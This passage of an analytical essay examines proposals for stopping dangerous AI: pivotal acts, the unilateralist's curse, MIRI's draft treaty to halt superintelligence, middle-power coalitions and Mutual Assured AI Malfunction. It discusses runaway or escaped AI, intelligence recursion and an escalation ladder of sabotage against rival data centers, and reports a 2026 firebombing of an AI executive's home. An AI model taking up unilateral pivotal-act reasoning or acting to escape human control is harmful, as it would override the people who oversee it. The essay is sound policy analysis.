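Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had argued against the idea two months before *AGI Ruin* appeared. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he describes meeting at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first lab with AGI should shut down the others by force. He accepts their premises that AGI could cause human extinction and that somebody will probably build an unsafe one if the world lets every project continue, but he doesn't think it follows that the first lab must stop the others itself. A lab will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it has AGI, and it can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

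Critch's more original objection is that the plan does damage long before anyone carries it out. The lab has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance toward the rest of the world, so other institutions become reluctant to work with it. Inside the lab, a new employee who voices doubts looks like a possible defector. Employees who leave for other companies spread the word that the lab is prepared to destroy its competitors' property. The competitors then have reason to fear for their safety and to race for AGI themselves, taking more risks. A team that has spent years preparing for one decisive moment will also feel pressure to act before somebody can stop it.

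Critch's position is close to Whyte's epistemology of coordination, although Critch reaches it by reasoning about consequences. Both writers judge a plan partly by how it affects relationships among the people who have to live with it.

Critch thinks humanity should have some emergency means of shutting down an AI that has escaped, or one that an irresponsible country is building, but objects to AI developers holding that power. In a follow-up that June, Critch called the alternative a pivotal process. Suppose the world needs a network of safeguards that shuts down runaway AI. A single institution imposing it on everybody would be a pivotal act. In a pivotal process, several states and companies would each build and install different parts of it, reaching the same outcome in smaller steps and with less cause for alarm, though Critch didn't promise that they would succeed.

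Yudkowsky replied that the process sounded less frightening only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would run the network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. As an easier test, he suggested getting a ban on gain-of-function research, the experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous. His questions are fair, because safeguards that must cover the whole planet need some way to deal with a country that won't join. That problem led him to the airstrike clause.

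Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, objected to treating the idea of a pivotal act as villainous. He argued that even if there is only a 10 percent chance that humanity will need one, making the subject taboo means giving up on the cases where it does. He also pointed out that a cautious decision can prevent some harm and still lead to a worse outcome. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented any harm that bad tests might have done, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, extra committees could slow down a careful lab while a careless one overtook it.

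Most of this dispute is about odds. Bensinger estimated that if something saves the future, there is about a 2 to 5 percent chance that it will be a pivotal process, and a commenter who sided with Critch gave almost the same figure for planned pivotal acts. One reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* thought the people it criticizes had made no logical mistake and were just much more pessimistic about convincing global institutions. Another reader questioned a premise Critch shares with them, arguing that if the first AGI is safe and its owners keep their lead, the owners might protect people by strengthening defenses and deterring attacks, without stopping the other projects.

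Yudkowsky's treaty proposals since 2023 begin with many governments deciding together, which puts them nearer to Critch's process than to a pivotal act.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why the world would get too many pivotal acts even if everyone who might attempt one were honest and wanted only the common good. When each of several groups can act alone, the one that goes ahead is likely to be the one that most overestimates the benefits.

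Their model is simple. An act has a true value *V*, which is negative if the act is harmful. Each of *N* groups estimates *V* with some random error, independently of the rest, and acts if its estimate is above zero. Take a harmful act with *V* = −1, and let the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A group then acts wrongly if its error is greater than 1, and the chance of that is

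*p* = 1 − *F*(1) ≈ 0.16

where *F*(1) is the chance that the error is at most 1. The chance that at least one group acts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The middle column of the table uses these figures. The last column doubles the standard deviation of the error to 2, which may be more realistic for an act unlike anything people have tried before.

| Groups able to act | Chance that at least one acts wrongly | The same, with errors twice as large |
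|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 31% |
| 5 | 58% | 84% |
| 10 | 82% | 98% |

One of the paper's historical examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium could produce an enormous explosion and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans would probably build a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later came to believe that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

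The figures for AI could be lower than those in the table. People at AI companies read the same essays and change jobs among the same few firms, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If they all made the same error, the chance would fall back to 16 percent however many groups there were, though no group could then correct the others. There may also be very few groups with a powerful enough AI. In Yudkowsky's forecast, however, the number grows from one to six in two years, and if all six could attempt the act, the chance would rise from 16 to about 65 percent.

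The unilateralist's curse also supports the case for doing something, because each AI developer judges for itself whether its next system is safe, and a single developer who is too optimistic could kill everybody. Yudkowsky starts from the same worry in a different form, so the curse supports his fear but undermines pivotal acts, one of the proposed remedies.

The curse also applies to agreements that any member of a group can block, and the calculation is the same with the sign reversed. Suppose ten well-meaning governments must all approve a treaty whose value to the world is 1. With the same errors as before, there is an 82 percent chance that at least one of them wrongly refuses. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply a strict standard of consent to the whole planet, because giving everybody a veto would stop many good measures along with the bad ones.

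The paper's remedy is a "principle of conformity," under which people who could act or block alone become more reluctant to do so. They can share their evidence and reasoning first or, if that isn't possible, require a higher estimate of the act's value before acting. When good and bad acts are equally likely, each of four groups should act only if its estimate is above 1, instead of above zero, by the paper's calculation. This lowers the chance that any of the four commits the harmful act in the example from 50 percent to about 9 percent, while an act with a value of +1 still goes ahead about 94 percent of the time. But a group needs a rough idea of how many others could act, which is hard to get when everyone's project is secret.

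*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that the original paper on the curse concedes that the historical record does not clearly support its principle. Scientists and dissidents have often been right to go ahead without permission. But other people could usually argue with them, compete with them or reverse what they did, whereas a pivotal act works only if nobody else can reverse it.

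### Who could consent

The standard of free, prior and informed consent seems impossible to meet here. A group that announced its plan would give rivals a reason to act first and governments a reason to seize its AI. If it kept the plan secret, the people affected could not consent to it beforehand. They would include everyone who uses the destroyed chips for something harmless and anyone the AI might kill by mistake.

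A group planning a pivotal act could ask people for their consent, but it keeps quiet because it expects too many to refuse or interfere. A defender could say that people would agree if they understood the danger. Doctors reason this way when they operate on an unconscious patient, but that patient can't be asked. The survivors of a pivotal act might be grateful afterward, but they would have trouble telling whether it had saved them. If it worked, the catastrophe would never happen, and the main evidence that it had been coming would be the word of the people who acted.

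People can consent in advance to an institution that sometimes acts by surprise. Voters don't approve each undercover investigation, but they can set the limits of police power and elect a legislature that reviews its use. Governments could likewise agree to authorize a body to shut down a runaway AI without warning, under public rules and answerable to courts afterward. This arrangement, which is roughly what Critch proposed, would satisfy much of what consent requires, and the shutdown would no longer be one group's decision.

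A group that succeeded alone would control the only AI of its kind and would have removed everyone else's means of building another. Even if the group started with no interest in power, nobody could make it give up the power it had gained.

### The hero in crisis thinking

Near the end of the essay on crisis epistemology, Whyte adds that crisis thinking rests on a conception of heroism that is "morally problematic." Whyte doesn't develop the remark, but it fits pivotal acts better than it fits any other proposal in this debate. In a pivotal act, a rescuer who understands the danger settles the matter with one deed, and everyone else is either an obstacle or someone to be saved.

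Whyte also quotes the geographers Mabel Gergan, Sara Smith and Pavithra Vasudevan, who found that many apocalypse stories blame general human frailty, avoid naming anyone responsible, and end "with triumph, a clear moral, and a clean slate." In the story of the pivotal act, the group most likely to save the world is an AI lab that has just won the race to build the dangerous technology, and that role makes it easy to forget that the lab helped create the emergency.

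A critic of the term on the forum LessWrong made a similar complaint from an engineer's point of view, arguing that talk of pivotal acts "nudges people to come up with heroic actions." Heroic firefighters can sometimes save a failing nuclear power plant, but most of its safety comes from many layers of dull precautions. A defender answered that we can learn little from the rarity of heroes in the past, because AGI is "a world-historical novelty." This is the presumption of unprecedentedness, and as Whyte warns, it sets aside what people already know, in this case about keeping complicated systems safe. The defender was right that AGI may behave like nothing before it, but the people and governments who would have to respond to a pivotal act are much more familiar.

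Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could carry out a pivotal act, so he is an odd fit for the role of hero. But the group that acts is still heroic in his argument, and readers can adopt that idea without sharing his pessimism.

### Attacks by individuals

Someone with no AI can also decide to save the world alone. The clearest recent case is the attack on Sam Altman's home on April 10, 2026. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, report that prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and that officers found a manifesto advocating the killing of AI companies' chief executives and investors. He pleaded not guilty. In June, police were looking for a woman they thought might have helped him, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. ABC7 San Francisco's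 *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) describes a July 8 hearing where a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing and new details emerged about the man's mental health.

Other threats had motives other than fear of extinction. Ellis and colleagues describe a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a fake name and allegedly threatened employees' children over what he called a theft. The note left at the Indianapolis councilor's home was about data centers.

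The response from MIRI's side was Yudkowsky's essay that month on lawful force, which relies partly on the claim that private attacks don't work. That claim may not restrain someone who concludes that an attack would work.

The unilateralist's curse makes such mistakes likely in a large group, even when each person is unlikely to make one. Suppose 50,000 people are very frightened of AI, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly concluding that an attack would help. The chance that at least one of them will do so is more than 99 percent. Groups that warn of extinction therefore need a flat rule against violence that holds even for a supporter who is certain that this case is the exception.

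## The 2025 draft agreement to halt superintelligence

In November 2025, four members of MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty that would carry out much of what Yudkowsky had asked for in TIME. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades. The draft has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign, but they want a text ready in case that changes.

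### What the draft would forbid

Nobody can reliably tell how capable an AI will be before training it, so the draft limits the computation used in training, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would have to submit the code, give officials supervised access to the data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval. People could keep using models from before the agreement, however large, but could give them at most 10^23 FLOP of further training.

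These limits are very low by the standards of late 2026. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at the upper limit would cost about a million dollars, and notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, used about four times as much computation. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language guide from May 2026, counts about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by 2025. The largest runs of that year used around 5 × 10^26, or 500 times the limit. AI companies seldom publish such figures, but if computation kept growing four- or fivefold a year, as it had before, the largest models of late 2026 used roughly 2,000 times the limit.

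MIRI admits that the upper limit is a gamble, because nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take. A limit that is too low would also leave "a huge amount of value on the table." MIRI argues for caution anyway, just as a driver in fog should brake if they know there is a cliff somewhere ahead.

The exemption for existing models has become riskier since August 2025. Scher and colleagues thought the models available then probably couldn't bring superintelligence much closer, but warned that if later models could, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. Models now do a growing share of the leading labs' research, so a treaty signed today might need those more invasive controls from the start.

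Governments would also have to know where the chips are. Under the draft, anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips from 2022, would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Companies could still own their chips and run existing models on them, but would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't verify.

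### The research ban and the owners of ordinary computers

The most unusual part of the draft is a ban on some AI research. The restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and better AI chips. Governments would only monitor some of this work, but nobody in a member country could fund, teach or publish the banned research. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

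Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea." Their reason for doing it anyway is that better algorithms would defeat any limit on chips. By the usual estimate, which Barnett (2025), one of the draft's authors, also cites, the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. To keep the same capability out of reach, governments would have to cut the limit on unmonitored chips at the same rate. After *t* years of unrestricted research, the limit would be

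*L* = 16 / 3^*t*

The table's last column converts the result into an equivalent number of home computers, using MIRI's estimate that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware.

| Years of research | Limit in H100s | Limit in consumer PCs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 48 to 160 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 16 to 53 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 5 to 18 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2 to 6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 to 2 |

After three years, a person with a few good gaming computers might be over the limit, and a year later one computer could be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say that doing so would certainly not be morally desirable. But if governments left the limit unchanged, the same calculation gives a different problem. Sixteen H100s would need two years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, long enough for somebody to notice. After three years of research, the same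 chips could reach the same capability in 27 days.

The true rate is uncertain. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the computation needed to catch up with an existing capability may fall by a factor of 60 a year. At that rate, the limit would drop to about a quarter of a chip in the first year. But Barnett points out that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Limits on chips would therefore slow the research too, and the table probably overstates how fast the limit would have to fall under a treaty.

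The research ban shifts the burden from everyone who owns a decent computer to a much smaller group. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Governments would keep track of where former AI researchers work, and American and Chinese officials could interview them. The penalties might be severe. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that members could explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. These measures would seriously restrict the freedom of thousands of people, but they are easier to defend than searching homes for computers. Without the research ban, the chip limits would need to be paired with another plan for the third year.

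### Who decides

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and the *Summary* says they may "perhaps ultimately" be the only ones. The Council would set policy, approve surprise inspections, and appoint the head of a technical body that runs the system from day to day. It could also amend the treaty, and its amendments would take effect as soon as the two governments agreed. Other members of the agreement could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them. Scher and colleagues say that this arrangement reflects geopolitical realities and that a small group can change the agreement quickly.

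The Council acts only by consensus. As the draft reads, the United States or China could therefore veto a surprise inspection of its own data centers, or a finding that it had broken the treaty, but no other country could. The United States and China would each monitor the other with its own intelligence services, and a third country that suspected either of them would also have to rely on its own.

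An earlier version was more democratic. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, every member has one vote in a conference that sets policy. The conference also elects ten of the Council's fifteen members. The other five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and most Council decisions need only a majority. According to its notes, a deal between the two leading countries would require less trust than a strong international organization and would let each country keep more autonomy.

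Flexibility is a weak argument for the smaller Council. Both versions let the head of the technical body change the limits immediately for 30 days in an emergency, so a quick response doesn't depend on the Council's size. Vetoes also make change harder. In the simple model behind the unilateralist's curse, every government is honest but has a 16 percent chance of misjudging a proposal. Two governments that must agree will block a good measure 29 percent of the time and pass a bad one about 2.5 percent of the time. A majority of fifteen will make either mistake about once in a thousand votes. The larger Council would do worse than that in practice, because real governments rely on each other's intelligence and vote in blocs, but the calculation still gives no reason to prefer a Council of two.

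A better reason for it is that the United States and China may refuse to join any treaty under which other countries can outvote them. That may well be true, but the other members should recognize it as an argument about power.

Taiwan would be in an even weaker position than those members. It makes most of the world's AI chips, so the agreement can't work without it. Because Taiwan's status is disputed, Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement without joining, as it already does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan would then have the obligations of a member without even the right to suggest an amendment.

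### Countries that stay out and countries that leave

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without restricting anyone else, somebody would catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the treaty to reach states that haven't joined.

Members would first pressure a non-party by restricting its supplies. They would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them, and they would need the coalition's permission to sell it any other "advanced" chip, a term that covers everything made with 28-nanometer technology or newer, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. In a companion post on non-party states, MIRI adds bans on importing those states' AI services, restrictions on raw materials for AI hardware, and sabotage of prohibited projects.

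If a country still seemed to be working toward superintelligence, the members could impose sanctions, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the Security Council. Article XII would then let any member take "Protective Actions," which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. The draft describes these as a last resort, though in an emergency a member could skip the earlier steps. The attacker would have to publish its purpose and the conditions under which it would stop, and could not use the action to annex territory or change a regime. It would have to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements."

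Article XII improves on the airstrike clause in the TIME op-ed, which gave the accused country no way to contest the evidence. Under the draft, a member has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Non-parties get no such hearing, although they are the most likely targets. They are also presumed guilty, because any unauthorized development above the limits counts as an attempt to create superintelligence. A non-party that spent $2 million training a model in its own languages could fall under that rule. The Council would review an attack only afterward, and the United States or China could apparently veto a finding against itself.

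A state may withdraw with twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to surrender or disable all its covered clusters and chip-making equipment, and it would remain open to Protective Actions afterward. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires 90 days' notice. The strict terms make sense because a country could otherwise join, stock up on chips and leave. But the Council can amend the treaty without a member's agreement, so a government could be bound by terms it never accepted and unable to leave without losing its covered clusters.

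The companion post also describes rewards for joining. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share the costs of monitoring. These offers could be worth a lot to a country with no large AI projects to give up. However, the treaty's articles set out the penalties in detail but don't promise the technical help or the cost-sharing. The draft does have the Council's members pay the regular budget, and an appendix suggests paying chip owners for their hardware or offering them cheap electricity.

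Adoption would come in stages. The United States and China might start with a joint promise not to be the first to launch AI cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. Later they would tell each other about their most powerful systems and give notice of large training runs. They would then test inspection methods together and negotiate binding limits. This is a sensible way for two suspicious governments to build trust. Other countries could join the early conversations and make voluntary disclosures, but the two powers would lead the negotiations over limits. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after November 2025, and that period has begun with no agreement in place.

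### Wartime alliances, Iran and North Korea

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) calls superintelligence a threat "unlike any humanity has previously faced," but still cites precedents for every article after the definitions. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the great powers scrap dozens of warships, and a 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues also warn that a precedent shows only that governments can take a measure, not that the measure will work. The draft does well on this point, but it is weak in the lessons it draws from some of the history.

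*The Coalition* compares the agreement to military alliances between enemies. Britain and the United States fought beside the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 percent of its annual GDP, which shows how much a government will pay when it believes a threat is real. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Washington and Beijing could never cooperate.

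Wartime allies also made decisions for people who weren't represented. At Yalta in 1945, Churchill, Roosevelt and Stalin settled Poland's eastern border with no Polish government present. In 1943, the US Army took land on the Columbia River for the Hanford plutonium works, and the Wanapum people lost their winter village there. *The Coalition* gives the cost of the war as a share of GDP and leaves out losses like these.

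The essay also claims that in the face of a serious enough threat, historical grievances become "a luxury that can no longer be afforded." MIRI is talking about rivalries between great powers, and it would be good if those powers set them aside. But to people with grievances against the great powers themselves, the sentence would mean much the same as Extinction Rebellion's remark that there was no time to argue about social justice.

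MIRI's companion post cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how to deal with countries that seek dangerous technology. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions, which hurt ordinary people as well as the government. Scher and colleagues admit that the pressure wasn't enough. Iran stayed in the treaty. The United States and Israel reportedly wrecked many of its centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm, and they bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

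The notes to the earlier draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website cite Iran as an example in the case for keeping chips in a few declared places. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to keep its working centrifuges at two sites, and both came under attack in 2025. The November draft drops the example from that passage but keeps the argument that chips in known places are easier to disable.

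A government deciding whether to join might conclude from Iran's case that joining would make it less safe. The United States abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran then went far beyond the deal's limits. Iran stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had declared its sites, and was bombed, while North Korea left the treaty, built nuclear weapons, and was not. If joining the AI agreement means giving the strongest powers a list of targets, smaller countries will want some assurance that those powers will keep their side of it. The draft offers little, since the powers they would need protection from run the Council.

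### The harms its authors concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information, burden industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They still think it is worth having because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable.

The concession about authoritarian rule is the most important. Centralized AI infrastructure, monitored training and lists of researchers would be useful to a repressive government. The authors reply that the present race is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close and someone can control it. But the race is the worst alternative to the draft, and a treaty with better safeguards might also be possible. For example,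 the draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families but gives scientists no way to appeal a false accusation of banned research.

The argument about lost benefits is blunter. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, another page on the book's website, grants that something would be lost if nobody could own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, but replies that a limit that is too low hampers a few people, while "erring too high means everyone dies." That reasoning alone would justify a limit of one chip just as well as eight. The November draft is more careful, setting the limit at 16, partly to spare hobbyists, and letting the technical body approve larger training runs for medicine and self-driving cars.

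The deadline matters less to the argument here than it did at Celilo. The case for the agreement rests mainly on the size of the danger, and its six-stage plan leaves time for objections. Urgency matters more in the military clause, which requires a country to try sanctions before attacking except in an emergency, and lets the country that wants to attack decide whether there is one.

### Equal limits and unequal control

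Countries without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds them more tightly than it binds the nuclear states, and Indian officials have called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft, Scher says that a key part of the treaty deal was to let the nuclear states keep their weapons while the others went without.

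The draft's central rule is that nobody may build a superintelligence and no group of countries may keep one. *The Coalition* stresses that the ban would apply to superpowers and international corporations as well as to terrorists and rogue states. The United States and China would have to stop the most advanced projects in the world, while most countries have no such project to stop.

The agreement would give members unequal control over the remaining models and chips. The two leading powers would keep their existing models and large stocks of chips. A member that wanted to build its own chip industry would need permission from both of them to import the equipment, and the Council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. These rules would help prevent a sudden race for superintelligence, but they would also keep other countries dependent on the present leaders for as long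 as the halt lasted.

Asking who wanted each measure before the emergency, as one can with the dam at Celilo, raises more doubt about the chip controls than about the halt. The halt would cost powerful companies a great deal, so it is hard to see it as a cover for their interests. But the United States was already restricting sales of AI chips to dozens of countries, partly because of its military rivalry with China, and Scher and colleagues cite those restrictions as a precedent. It would still have reasons to keep them if the fear of superintelligence passed.

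Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending the agreement, including a multi-year record of success in making AI safe, but leave the details open. In a LessWrong discussion of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, one reader answered the complaint that the treaty has no exit plan by pointing out that it creates a body with the power to change the rules. But either of the Council's two member governments could block a change, so the controls could outlast the danger if one government found them useful.

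The draft fails the standard of free, prior and informed consent for non-parties, and whether it meets that standard for members depends on the final terms. A government that joined after a real negotiation, with a vote on amendments and a way to challenge the two leading powers, would have consented far more fully than one that signed to keep its supply of chips. The version on the book's website is much closer to the first case, so a halt doesn't have to leave every decision to two countries.

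### A halt led by middle powers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* starts with the countries that the draft would ask to follow. It argues that countries too weak to win the race can't stop the superpowers on their own, so they may end up allying with one and hoping that it respects their sovereignty after it wins. It calls this the "Vassal's Wager" and proposes instead a coalition that starts without either superpower and puts pressure on both.

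The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. They would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with outsiders. A country that crossed agreed limits on AI research would face sanctions, then broad embargoes, and eventually complete economic isolation. All the members would act at the same time so that the target couldn't retaliate against only one of them. As the coalition grew, staying outside would become more expensive, until each superpower had a reason to join before its rival did. The members could then adopt an inspection system like MIRI's.

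In extreme cases the coalition would treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defense. Middle powers would then be threatening the strongest countries in the world, the reverse of the usual pattern in Whyte's cases. Their military threat would also be less believable, because the United States and China can retaliate with nuclear weapons. The coalition would rely mostly on trade pressure, and the proposal concedes that even complete isolation might not stop a superpower that believed it was about to win.

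The coalition could also break up if Washington offered each member a separate deal for leaving or threatened the poorest members first. Heavy penalties for leaving might hold the group together, but they would recreate the problem with MIRI's withdrawal clause, which makes it very hard for a country to withdraw consent that it could easily give.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars have never agreed on what counts as a middle power, and that the idea of relying on such countries to govern AI has critics. The proposal avoids having to define the term by setting thresholds for economic output and population. The European Union and India together would just about meet both, with roughly 23 percent of the world's population. The United States and China together have about 21 percent. Either plan could therefore begin with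 nearly four fifths of humanity outside it, and both would impose trade restrictions on a small country that hadn't joined.

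## Sabotage between rival states: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence. It needs no signed treaty. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) described it in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

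### The ladder of sabotage

If only one state had superintelligence, it might invent new weapons so fast that nuclear deterrence no longer protected its rivals. The three authors compare this imbalance to the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that an American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia. The developer might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger its rivals and allies too. Other states therefore have a motive to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or fail.

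They also have the means. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most labs is poor, and the supply of the best chips is easy to disrupt. A rival could begin by spying on a project and then covertly degrade its training runs. If the developer carried on, the rival could move to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centers, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by David Abecassis, credits this gradual escalation with giving the developer a chance to back down at each step and letting the attacker find out whether a milder measure is enough.

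Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect governments not to rush for control because a rival would sabotage the project before it was finished. They say these incentives already exist and recommend ways to make the standoff more stable. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, separates the forecast from the recommendation, which is useful because someone can expect states to sabotage each other without wanting them to.

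The forecast could hold even if superintelligence delivers less than its builders hope. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that foreign governments may fear an American monopoly on powerful AI, and be tempted to start a preventive conflict, even while it is deeply uncertain whether such a monopoly would bring lasting dominance. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country could get so far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a small lead could grow very quickly once AI does the research.

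### How MAIM differs from a halt

Under MAIM, each state decides for itself what it won't tolerate, judges from its own intelligence gathering whether a rival has done it, and chooses the response, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would have inspectors enforce a published limit on training. AI development continues as long as it stays within what rivals will tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion," in which AIs carry out AI research with full autonomy and design their own successors. They hope to hold this off for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

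Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to cooperation, because wary rivals won't accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop cheating. The threat of sabotage would give states a reason to let inspectors in. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when sabotage is justified but is supposed to get them by threatening sabotage. It could avoid this problem by threatening something other than the suspected project, but that would amount to blackmail.

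In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organization RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that the threat of sabotage is "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is also unilateral and coercive, so sabotaging it is self-defense. That seems right if a government is making such a bid. But a government might be racing only because it fears its rival, and then each side can describe its own sabotage as self-defense and its rival's as aggression.

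The unilateralist's curse applies here too. Suppose three states can each sabotage a harmless project, and each has a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, the same figure used earlier for pivotal acts. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one attacks is about 40 percent. Sharing intelligence could lower that chance, but rivals have little reason to do so.

### Red lines and hidden projects

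An intelligence recursion is a hard red line to enforce because AI can take over research gradually. Abecassis compares this to "salami slicing," in which a state advances in steps so small that no single one seems to justify a response. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the early stages are arguably visible already, because AI engineering now relies so much on AI coding agents.

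Abecassis also worries that a recursion could finish before anyone had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence. They add that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the US power grid. If talks fail, a state can use a small act of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far.

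The power grid comparison is weaker than it looks because anyone can notice a blackout, but it is much harder for outsiders to know what a data center is computing. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, focuses on this problem, and Rendall and colleagues note that governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. Two governments could therefore each believe they are ahead and expect to win a war.

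Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they attribute the danger to the race to build superintelligence, which would create it even without MAIM. This is their best general reply, and it means critics should compare MAIM with an uncontrolled race as well as with peace. The reply doesn't show that MAIM is better than a treaty. Abecassis would prefer a regime that sets the limit much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, where other states could see a violation.

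### Whether losing a project is enough to deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to compare the AI race with a nuclear standoff. Let *I* be the cost of attempting a nuclear first strike, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *π* the chance that it succeeds. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

*T* = (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

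Suppose a government would lose 1 unit by making the attempt and another 100 through retaliation if it failed, and the chance of success is 10 percent. The prize must be worth more than 910 units to justify the attempt, so the government has good reason to wait. The same paper argues that this kind of deterrence fails in an AI race, because nobody can retaliate once one side has an AI that dominates everyone else, and because the side that waited also suffers if the AI escapes control.

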